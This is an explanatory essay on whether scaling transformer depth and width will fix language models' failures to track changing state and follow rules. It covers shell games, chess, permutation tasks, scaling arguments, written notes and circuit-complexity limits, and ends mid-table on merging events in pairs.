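# Will larger and deeper language models stop losing track of the world's state and breaking rules?

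## State, rules and the parts of a transformer

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to write software, play games and carry out long office tasks. Most of this work involves situations that change, such as when a variable takes a new value, a chess piece moves or a customer cancels half an order. Language models sometimes lose track of these changes, and they sometimes break rules that they can state correctly. Researchers disagree about whether larger models with more layers will stop doing this, partly because "larger" can mean several different things.

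### State and update rule

The *state* of a situation is the set of facts that one must know to say what can happen next. In chess that means the position of every piece, plus a few facts that a photograph of the board would not show, such as whose turn it is and whether each king may still castle. An *update rule* gives the new state from the old state and the latest event. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write this as

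s_t = f(s_(t-1), x_t)

where s_t is the state after t events, x_t is the event number t, and f is the update rule. *State tracking* means working out the current state from a starting state and a sequence of events.

The first example is a shell game. Three identical cups stand in a row with a ball under the left one, and someone swaps the cups four times.

| Event | Cups that change places | Ball before | Ball after |
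|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | left and middle | left | middle |
| x_2 | middle and right | middle | right |
| x_3 | left and middle | right | right |
| x_4 | middle and right | right | middle |

The update rule is simple: if the ball is at one of the two places named, it moves to the other, and otherwise it stays put. But the order of the swaps matters. If the last two happened in the opposite order, the ball would end up on the left, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find it. Order doesn't matter in every tracking problem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a single light switch, where all that matters about the history is whether the number of flips is odd or even.

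An ordinary program finds such swaps trivial. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a simple text-matching pattern that picked out the swapped pair in each line, together with a small program that applied the swaps, solved all 15 test documents, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 events. Models that watch the shell game on video do much worse. When they answered directly, they scored between 15% and 42% in the tests of *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026), where guessing gives 33%. (Video adds a problem of perception, so that result is not purely about tracking.)

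### How a model can recite a rule and still break it

Some rules, such as "Answer in French", forbid the same things throughout a conversation, so they need no state. Many other rules depend on state. For example, what a spending limit forbids depends on how much has already been spent.

Chess is the clearest case. As *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) points out, the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, but applying them requires reconstructing the board. A white bishop on c1 can move to g5 only if d2, e3 and f4 are empty. Suppose White's pawn left d2 early in the game and a knight landed there six moves later. A model that works from the list of moves, and whose internal record of the board lacks the knight, will treat the bishop's move as legal, even if it can explain correctly how bishops move.

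So an illegal move can have three quite different causes:

- **The rule is missing or wrong.** The model works from some other rule than the real one.
- **The state is lost.** The rule is right, but the model applies it to a situation that no longer exists.
- **The application fails.** The model has the right rule and the right state, and still produces a move that the two together forbid.

Errors of all these kinds seem to appear in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), which tested models on games with formally specified rules. In a game named farmers, a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any others. This rule runs against common sense, and the study lists the game under rules that models invented or "corrected". In small versions of checkers, models carried facts about the board's squares into later states although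 no rule preserved them. In a game that allows movement in only four directions, models tended to propose diagonal moves. The checkers error is hard to classify from the output alone. It looks like a bad record of the state, but a model with a faulty update rule, which wrongly assumes that facts persist until something removes them, would make the same mistake.

Experimenters can separate the causes of these errors by giving the model some of what it needs and seeing which errors remain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the prompt contains the plan and all the necessary facts, so the model only has to look up values and keep a running sum. *ChessQA* (2025) has separate questions for reading a board, finding a legal move and updating the board after up to 15 moves. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) replaces the model's own history, which may contain mistakes,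 with the correct one before each step. Two of the models tested, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini, still struggled, so at least part of their difficulty was in applying the rule. *LLM CHESS* (2025) records models choosing illegal moves even when given a list of the legal ones.

A weaker check is to ask the question with no events. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three people who trade the objects they are holding. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, answered every question correctly before any trade, 62% after one trade and 25% after three, with three possible answers to each question. The perfect score before any trade rules out a misreading of the question. But a long history can't explain the fall after a single trade, and the model may not have been able to apply even one swap reliably.

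The distinction matters because making a model larger might fix one fault but not another. To tell which, we need to know what the model does with its input.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains the transformer's steps in non-technical terms.

The text first becomes a row of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's *width*, commonly several thousand.

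These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, and the number of layers is the model's *depth*. Each layer does two jobs. In the first, *attention*, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. This is how the list for "bank" can come to include the information that "river" appeared earlier. In the second job, a small network processes each token's numbers separately. Both jobs add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this as a running stream of information for each token, from input to output.

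After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass* and produces one prediction. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

The *parameters* are the numbers that determine what the layers compute. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. They therefore store any update rule the model has learned, but they can't store the state of a particular game, which has to be in the numbers attached to the tokens or in the text itself.

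### Information moves only upward

Within a forward pass, results travel forward along the text and up through the layers, never back down. As the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, an early layer working on the current word can therefore use what early layers computed for previous words, but not what late layers computed for them. Those results become available only in the late layers, when little processing remains.

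In the cups example, suppose that layer 10 computes the ball's position after the first swap, "middle". The tokens of the second swap can use that result from layer 11 onward, so the model can compute the next position, "right", at layer 11 at the earliest, and the result of the third swap at layer 12. Mozer and colleagues conclude that each new state must be computed in a deeper layer than the last, until the model runs out of layers. This holds for a model that applies events one at a time. A model can also merge neighbouring swaps into one combined rearrangement and then apply that, which takes far fewer layers, so the number of updates a model can follow is not simply its number of layers.

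The restriction comes from how transformers are trained, and it applies even in a live conversation, where the late results for the first swap already exist by the time the model processes the second. During training, the whole text is available in advance, and the hardware runs all its tokens through layer 1 together, then through layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 needed the finished results for the previous token, each token would have to wait for the one before it. Nostalgebraist thinks this parallel training accounts for most or all of the transformer's advantage over older *recurrent models*, which carry a stored state from each token to the next and update it.

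A model can get around this restriction with *written reasoning*, also known as chain of thought or "thinking", which is intermediate text that the model produces and reads back before it answers. If the model writes "the ball is now in the middle", those words become part of the input, and the next forward pass has them from layer 1. This brings a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, but it takes extra forward passes.

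Writing the state down does not guarantee that the model will use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The fast version said its number was below 60 and, two guesses later, that it was above 70. The thinking version wrote in its reasoning that the number was 42 and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42. In the terms above, the first error looks like a lost state and the second like a failure of application.

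### What "larger" can mean

In the plain design, a layer of width d holds about 12d² parameters, so a model with L layers holds about 12Ld². Doubling the depth doubles the parameters, and doubling the width quadruples them. Therefore, for a long time, "more parameters" was a fair shorthand for "deeper and wider".

Parameter count is no longer a good guide to a model's depth. Many current models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a layer contains many alternative small networks and each token goes through only a few of them. The technical summary *DeepSeek V4* compares two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and its predecessor V3 has 671 billion, yet both have 61 layers and a width of 7,168. All the growth came from more and bigger experts. The plain formula would give a model of that shape about 38 billion parameters. DeepSeek says that 49 billion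 of V4-Pro's parameters are active for any one token. The same mismatch appears between companies. The model card of *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, while Llama 3.1 405B, with a seventh of the parameters, has 126 layers according to Barolo.

Training data and the computation used to answer also grow along with models. DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4 has three reasoning modes, from quick replies to extended reasoning, and switching between them doesn't change its parameters. Developers usually increase several of these factors at once, so when a new model tracks state better than an old one, the improvement alone doesn't show which factor caused it. The question here is about the effects of depth and width, with data and written reasoning treated as separate, rival explanations.

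### The permutation task

To study tracking by itself, researchers mostly use the *permutation task*, an enlarged shell game. A model receives a few objects in order and a series of rearrangements, and reports the final order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives an example with five objects, A B C D E. The first rearrangement, 42315, sends the first object to place 4, the second to place 2, and so on, which gives D B C A E. The second, 12534, rearranges this new order in the same way and gives D B A E C.

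Five objects have 120 possible orders, and the version of the task that allows all of them is called S5. A5 allows only the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can reach. Merrill and colleagues used A5 partly because it can be compared with adding numbers on a clock face with 60 hours, which also has 60 states. If a model learns the clock task but fails on A5, the number of states can't be the reason.

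Such tasks are useful partly because they are easy to control. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) note that an experimenter can set the number of states and the length of the sequence independently, and that language understanding and memorized examples neither help nor hinder the model. The paper treats a chess move, a variable assignment and a swap of two entities alike, as updates that can be combined with other updates.

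The deeper reason is a theorem from the 1980s by the computer scientist David Barrington. Li and colleagues explain that it implies a broad class of tracking problems, including the simulation of any machine with a finite number of states, can be converted into permutation tracking with five or more objects. A method that solved the permutation task at every length would therefore carry over to all of them. Merrill and colleagues also converted the permutation task into chess. They place a rook and four queens side by side and turn each rearrangement of the five pieces into a fixed series of moves, so anything that can track every possible chess game must be able to solve S5. The permutation task is even easier to write as code. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses a benchmark of Python lines that reassign five variables at once.

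These conversions concern the worst case. Real chess games seldom shuffle five pieces this way, and the chess result depends on a notation that gives only the squares a piece leaves and enters. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that standard notation, which also identifies the piece, may be easier. For programs, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, distinguish four kinds of assignment: setting a constant once, overwriting a variable with a new value, changing it by reference to itself (x = x + 3), and swapping it with another variable. S5 belongs with the swaps, the hardest kind, and they suggest that the easier kinds may be more typical of practical work. After a plain overwrite, the last line that sets x contains its value, whereas after a swap that line only names y, whose value depends on what happened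 to y earlier.

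## Four answers and the reasoning behind each

Researchers and commentators give four main answers to whether larger models will stop making these mistakes. Some expect size to be enough. Some think the one-way flow of information through the layers prevents this, and others blame what training rewards. The fourth answer is that a single forward pass doesn't have to track the state, because a model can write the state down or keep it in a program. Some of these answers are compatible, since someone can believe both that one forward pass has a hard limit and that a large model with a notepad will get through any task people give it.

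### Size will be enough

The general form of this view is the *scaling hypothesis*. In the 2020 essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, the blogger Gwern describes it as the theory that "intelligence is 'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms", applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. According to the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they only need to train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. Gwern wrote the essay just after the release of GPT-3, two years before ChatGPT, and another blogger, Goedecke, credits it with broadly predicting what followed.

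Gwern was writing about intelligence in general, but the argument also applies to state tracking. A model that has lost track of the position in a chess game will give high probabilities to moves that aren't played, and training penalizes it for each of them. A small model can reduce its errors much more by learning vocabulary, grammar and common facts than by learning to track the board. A larger model has capacity left over to reduce rarer kinds of error, including those it can avoid only by tracking the board correctly.

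The argument depends on the data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) lists conditions for scaling to work. One is a training objective that brings the model ever closer to the data as the model gets better at it. Another is data that are learnable but almost unlimited in complexity. If the data are too simple, a model learns them completely and making it larger doesn't help. For state tracking, this suggests that size helps only to the extent that the training text contains changing situations that a model must follow to predict the text well.

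A more specific argument comes from arithmetic. Suppose that a model performs each step of a task correctly with probability p, that p stays the same throughout, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is then p^t. The *horizon length* H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^t equal to s and solving for t gives the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

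H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon of 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake | Steps with a 90% chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times longer. On a test of single steps, however, going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, so the model seems to be running out of room to improve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the same point about steady doubling. A model must raise its accuracy per step from 50% to 71% to extend its horizon from one step to two, but only from 97.9% to 98.9% to extend it from 32 steps to 64. So the length of task that models can complete may grow exponentially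 while their scores on short tests barely move.

On this view, it also doesn't matter that no model will be perfect at every length, because real tasks have limited length. A chess game in which each side makes 40 moves requires 80 updates to the board. A model that gets each update right 99.94% of the time will follow about 95% of such games to the end without a mistake.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion in a 2023 slide deck, which includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that a model generates text one token at a time, each based on the text so far.) *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* took its two assumptions largely from that deck. If p is below 1, p^t goes to zero as the task gets longer. Both readings are mathematically correct. They differ over how small the error rate can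 get compared with the length of the tasks people care about, and the formula doesn't settle that. The answer also depends on how much reliability a user needs. A model with a horizon of 693 steps by the usual standard has only a 90% chance of getting through 105 steps.

The most direct objection is that p is not constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this assumption and found that accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, partly because a model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Larger models without written reasoning had this problem too. The formula also assumes that models never correct their mistakes, so a model that does will last longer than the formula predicts. More importantly, the formula shows how much a high p would help, but not whether adding parameters or layers can produce one.

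### The layers run out

Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that making models larger and deeper can't fix some kinds of tracking failure. If a model has to store each new state in a higher layer than the last, it eventually runs out of layers, so adding more only delays the failure. Adding parameters without adding layers doesn't delay it at all. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is much larger than V3 but no deeper, so by this argument it has no more room for successive updates.

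The one-way flow can also cause errors long before the layers run out. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a 2025 conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user said that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When the user asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, the model advised against sandals for fishing at a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred was likely to find an ATM at this bank, and the model answered that it was highly likely, since most banks near popular fishing waters have one.

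The explanation comes from Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2025), in *Racing Thoughts*. Their title refers to race conditions, which are faults in a computer program whose result depends on which of two processes finishes first. They used a shorter version of the puzzle, in which Lepori and colleagues say only that John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and then ask whether he can make an ATM transaction. The error arises in steps:

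1. In the lowest layers, the model's numbers for "bank" are a mixture of the two meanings, river bank and money bank.
2. Attention brings in "fishing", and several layers up the numbers for "bank" settle on the river.
3. The words of the question pass through the same layers. In the low ones they can read only the unsettled version of "bank", and "ATM" favours the financial meaning.
4. If the model forms its yes or no from that early reading, the correct meaning arrives too late to change the answer.

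Lepori and colleagues observed the first two steps with Patchscopes, a method that gets a model to put its internal values into words. They also report causal evidence, and interventions that reduce the error while the model is running. Mozer and colleagues draw the settling at the sixth layer, so layers 1 to 5 can't use the result when the model processes any later word. They note that this chain has only two inferences and that the model studied, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, was reasonably capable. They therefore expect worse failures in long conversations among several people.

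The short puzzle is better evidence for this explanation than the conversation about Fred. In that conversation, the model had already written the correct meaning, "river bank," in its first reply. Those words were part of the input when the question about the ATM arrived, so even layer 1 had access to them. The model's failure to use them is more like Gemini answering "lower" to a correct guess of 42 than like one caused by a result being available only in a high layer.

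The main objection to the wider argument, which Mozer and colleagues describe themselves, is that a model need not apply events one at a time. It can merge them instead. To find whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even, a model can work out the answer for each pair of digits in one layer, for groups of four in the next, and so on, so ten layers are enough for about a thousand digits. Mozer and colleagues also note that a model can often look up an earlier fact instead of carrying it forward, and that it can divide the state into parts, such as the locations of two people, and update each part separately. They reply that the proofs about merging show that suitable networks exist, not that training finds them. That is a fair reply, but it means the obstacle is in training rather than in the model's design.

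Mozer and colleagues also acknowledge, in a footnote, that newer and more powerful models make the "bank" error much less often, but they maintain that the example still exposes a basic limit. The limit on the flow of information is real. But if models with the same one-way flow now mostly get the question right, the design made the error possible but not inevitable. Perhaps newer models settle the word's meaning in a lower layer, or form their answer in a higher one.

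### Training rewards plausible text

Even if the layers could hold an exact method for tracking the state, training has to find it. Next-token training rewards any method that makes the right continuation more likely. A *shortcut*, which works on familiar inputs without applying the update rule, can often do this. In most stories, for example, an object is in the last place the text connects with it. A model that relies on this pattern will be right nearly all the time, but it will fail at the shell game, where the ball's position may depend on swaps that don't mention the ball. Because the shortcut already predicts most text well, training puts little pressure on the model to learn the update rule.

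The best-known advocate of a view like this is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), he defined a world model as a stable, lasting internal record of the things in some part of the world, which the system can update as they change. An ant has one, since it keeps a running estimate of its location as it wanders, which lets it walk straight home. So does an ordinary chess program, which stores the board and updates it after every move. Marcus thinks language models extract correlations from text and never build a world model.

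Marcus's main example is chess. A model can play the opening without a world model, because the same sequences appear on thousands of web pages and it can continue them from statistics alone. After White's first move only 20 positions are possible, and few of those are common. By the middle of the game there are billions, so memorized sequences stop being useful and models begin to make illegal moves. When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said no and explained why. A reader then sent him a game in which ChatGPT had made that move. He also quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

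Other evidence in the essay is weaker. Marcus played tic-tac-toe against the model Grok 3 using the letters y and z instead of X and O. He won in four moves, and Grok didn't detect his three in a row. But he gives no result for the same model with X and O, so it isn't clear that the unfamiliar letters caused the failure.

Marcus's essay makes two claims. The first, that nobody designed a database or a board into these models, is true. The second is that training doesn't produce an equivalent, though Marcus grants one exception. In January 2023, researchers reported that a network held a model of the board in the game Othello, which he calls the only solid result of its kind he has seen. This case shows that a neural network can learn to represent a board that nobody built into it. How often this happens and how well the result holds up in unfamiliar positions are still in dispute.

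LeCun also blames training, but for a different reason. To him, a world model predicts the result of an action so that a system can plan. In an April 2026 lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, he said that building such systems will require training on images, video, audio and scientific data instead of huge amounts of text. He also dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars to pursue the alternative. In a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he asks for systems that learn from the senses, have consistent memory and can plan. More recently, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called language models "completely useless" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data.

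LeCun's point about the senses may be right for robots, but it can't explain why a model loses track of a ball under a cup when the text describes every swap. A short program with no senses gets the answer right from the same information. His remarks on planning are more relevant. In a 2026 conversation, *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), he says that language models can't search for an answer and "just produce an answer, a token", whereas real reasoning means mentally simulating what would happen.

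Defenders of scaling disagree with Marcus and LeCun about the effect of the same training objective. A shortcut that is right 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and once a model has learned everything easier, it can improve only by getting those remaining cases right. Who is right depends on how many such cases the training text contains, and on whether a larger model handles them by learning the rule or by learning more shortcuts. Developers also no longer train models only to predict text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, may weaken its tendency to simply continue what came before.

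The blogger Scott Alexander raised another objection in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He thinks that people don't have clean world models either, but messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, a model's errors show that its approximation is poor, not that it lacks something scaling could never supply. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a few silly mistakes that a model understands nothing. It is less reassuring to someone who needs every move to be legal, because approximations fail in rare positions.

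Marcus's position has moved a little. In April 2026, he wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the programming tool Claude Code was impressive but still makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted. He argued that hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols are a stronger starting point. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product explicitly create and use symbolic world models. He labelled the post very tentative and said the key question is how robust this ability is.

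### The model can keep the state elsewhere

Marcus was impressed that Astra wrote its world models down. The tests used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept notes while playing, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of the controls, or the next few actions in order.

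A model that reads its own notes back has to apply only one event at a time, so its number of layers no longer limits how many events it can track. The horizon formula becomes relevant again, because accuracy now depends on how often the model gets a single update right, including the reading and the writing. If larger models make fewer mistakes per update, this answer and the one about size support each other.

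A program can take over even that. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others for combat and the guards' patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Once such a program is correct, it updates the game's state exactly, however long the game runs. The method doesn't require a giant model. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to an entry from Tufa Labs in which a small open-source model keeps the game's state in Python.

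Mozer and colleagues accept that written reasoning gets around the depth limit, but they call it "a cop out" for simple everyday inferences. They say it is fine to talk yourself through a calculus problem, but a bit strange to have to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related. They would prefer recurrent designs that update the state internally. LeCun, in the conversation with Gamble, calls chain of thought "very, very inefficient". These objections are about the method's inefficiency and how unlike human thought it is, and they don't show that it gives wrong answers.

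A stronger objection is that the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups. In the standard one, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. These were precise but left out things it needed, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, the software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and the best score was 99.9%. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", the second setup raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so what the model could carry over seems to have mattered more than how long it reasoned.

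Writing also doesn't help if the model has the wrong rule. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the same benchmark, although both reasoned in writing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces, found that the models often understood the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusions from it about how the game worked. So something other than writing must separate Astra from these models. It could be size, training or both, but as Marcus complains, little is known about how Astra works.

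Programs also have limits. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that a model must still reliably call the right tool at the right moment. The ARC-AGI-3 games suit programs unusually well because their rules are fixed and involve no chance. A customer's partly cancelled order, described over twenty emails, is harder to represent with variables.

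### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments or proofs could settle:

- How many updates can one forward pass make with a given number of layers, and does extra width help? If a model must apply events one at a time, each added layer buys about one more event. If it can merge them in pairs, each added layer doubles the number.
- Which method does training find? A model that has learned shortcuts should improve with size on familiar kinds of sequence and still fail on longer or stranger ones. A model that has learned the update rule should manage both.
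- When a model makes an illegal move, does it have the right board internally? Marcus's explanation requires that it doesn't. If the board is there, the fault lies in how the model uses it.
- With training data and written reasoning held fixed, how far does the error rate per step fall as models grow, and does it stay low late in a long task? The case for size needs both.
- If a model writes the state down after every event, how large does it have to be to get each update right? If a small model does as well as a huge one, size matters for discovering the rules and hardly at all for tracking. And if a recurrent model can do the same without writing anything, Mozer and colleagues are right that the notes are only a workaround.

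## What extra layers and extra width make computable

Mozer and colleagues argue that the layers run out, and the reply is that a model can merge events. Both are claims about what layers can compute, and computer scientists have proved a good deal about this for idealized transformers. Their results concern the best possible parameters, so if they prove that a transformer can't do something, no trained model of that kind can do it. A proof that a transformer can do something shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

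### The limit at a fixed depth

The proofs compare transformers with circuits. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) defines a Boolean circuit as a network of gates that each perform one logical operation on bits. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which roughly measures how long the computation takes with as much as possible done in parallel. Its size is the number of gates.

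Two classes of problems matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using threshold gates. A threshold gate reads any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. Longer inputs may need more gates, up to a fixed power of the input length n, but not more depth.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate reads at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

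A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Attention mostly takes weighted averages over earlier tokens, and threshold gates are well suited to the counting and adding this requires. A threshold circuit of some constant depth can therefore imitate one layer, and a circuit 60 times as deep can imitate 60 layers, however long the text is. The standard proof, which Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extend in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, assumes *log precision*, meaning that the model stores each value in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. That is about as many bits as it takes to number the tokens, which is 20 for a text of a million tokens. London and Kanade cite a later proof by Chiang that allows far more bits, so greater precision doesn't get around the limit.

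The permutation task S5, on the other hand, is *complete* for NC1 by Barrington's theorem, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and every other problem in the class can be converted into it by simple means. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could solve S5 at every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1 and the two classes would be equal. If they are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve S5 at every length. The same holds for A5.

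Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, call this a widely held conjecture, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still states it as an assumption in November 2026. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture about circuits, VP ≠ VNP. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and proving it doesn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. If they turned out to be equal, the limit would disappear and some transformer of fixed depth could solve S5, because London and Kanade prove that log-precision transformers can solve everything in TC0 if the input includes enough meaningless filler tokens.

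Extra width doesn't lift the limit either. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the text's length. A wider layer does more computation in parallel, which makes the equivalent circuit larger but no deeper. Filler tokens also allow more parallel computation without adding successive steps.

The limit also concerns sequences that can grow without bound. For any particular length, a shallow transformer with enough width can solve the task, if only by storing the answer to every possible sequence. For ten A5 rearrangements, that table would have 60^10 entries, or about 600 quadrillion. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the width that a fixed-depth model needs grows faster than any power of the sequence length, but the theorem doesn't give a length at which a real model must fail.

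### Four levels of difficulty

Many tracking problems are easier than S5, and the limit doesn't apply to them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* sorts all problems with a finite number of states into four levels, which correspond to the four kinds of assignment described earlier. It relies on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965, which says that simple parts can reproduce any machine with finitely many states if each part responds to those before it. The parts are switches that change once and stay that way, memory cells that keep the last value written, counters that wrap around after a prime number of steps, and indivisible groups such as A5. A problem's level depends on the hardest part it needs.

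| Level (name in algebra) | Line of code | Transformers that can handle it at every length |
|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | Fixed precision is enough |
| Overwrite (aperiodic) | `var x = 4; ... x = 2` | Mixed precision handles some cases, log precision all |
| Increment (soluble) | `x = x + 3` | Log precision handles all cases |
| Swap (general finite) | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | None, if TC0 and NC1 differ |

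Fixed precision means the number of bits stays the same however long the text gets. Mixed precision is the same, except that the model computes attention's averages more exactly. The entries for log precision assume idealized attention, which averages over the tokens with the highest score and ignores the rest. It is an open question whether ordinary attention with log precision can handle every increment problem. The fixed-precision result depends somewhat on how the hardware rounds, and some ways of summing numbers make a few overwrite problems solvable too.

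The levels differ in what attention has to find. For a write-once problem, it only has to detect whether a certain token occurred earlier. For an overwrite, it has to find the latest assignment to x, which means weighting later positions above earlier ones. With a fixed number of bits, neighbouring positions far into a long text become hard to tell apart. The order of increments doesn't matter, so the model can count how often each one occurs, multiply each count by the size of the increment, add the results, and take the remainder. The paper gives an eight-layer construction that does this for a counter of any prime size and text of any length.

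The shell game with three cups turns out to be at the increment level, although it consists of swaps. Number the places 0, 1 and 2 from the left, and let numbers wrap around, so that −1 means 2. Swapping the left and middle cups moves a ball from place p to place 1 − p. Swapping the middle and right cups moves it to 0 − p, and swapping the outer two moves it to 2 − p. If s_1 to s_4 are the numbers 1, 0 or 2 that belong to four successive swaps, a ball that started on the left ends at

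s_4 − s_3 + s_2 − s_1

In the example at the start, the four numbers are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gives −2. That wraps around to 1, the middle. A model can compute this by counting how often each swap occurs at odd and at even positions in the list, and the number of layers this takes doesn't depend on the length of the game. With four objects the problem still breaks down into counters, although in more stages. Five is the smallest number for which it doesn't, which is why researchers use S5 and A5. (The same algebraic fact rules out a general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree.)

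A model that loses track of a ball under three cups has not reached the theoretical limit for transformers with log precision. Any proof that it must fail would have to rely on another constraint, such as low precision or very few layers.

It is less clear how much ordinary work needs the harder levels. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* measures a program's *sensitivity*, the number of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. Write-once and overwrite problems have low sensitivity, because later assignments erase the effects of earlier ones. Increment and swap problems have high sensitivity. Programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, cluster at very low and very high sensitivity. This is good evidence that real code often requires more than finding the latest assignment. But because increment problems are also highly sensitive, it doesn't show that real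 code often contains problems that a fixed number of layers can't solve.

### Merging events in pairs

S5 becomes computable if the number of layers can grow with the length of the sequence, and the growth required is slow. Eight swaps of the three cups illustrate why. The first four are the ones from the original example, and the next four are middle and right, left and middle, and then left and right twice.

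Instead of following the ball, a model can work out what each pair of neighbouring swaps does to a ball at any place. It then merges the merged pairs, and so on:

| Round | Swaps merged | A ball on the left goes | A ball in the middle goes | A ball on the right goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | right | left | middle |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | right | left | middle |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | middle | right | left |
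| 1 | 7 and 8 | left | middle | right |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | middle | right | left |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | middle | right | left |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | right | left | middle |

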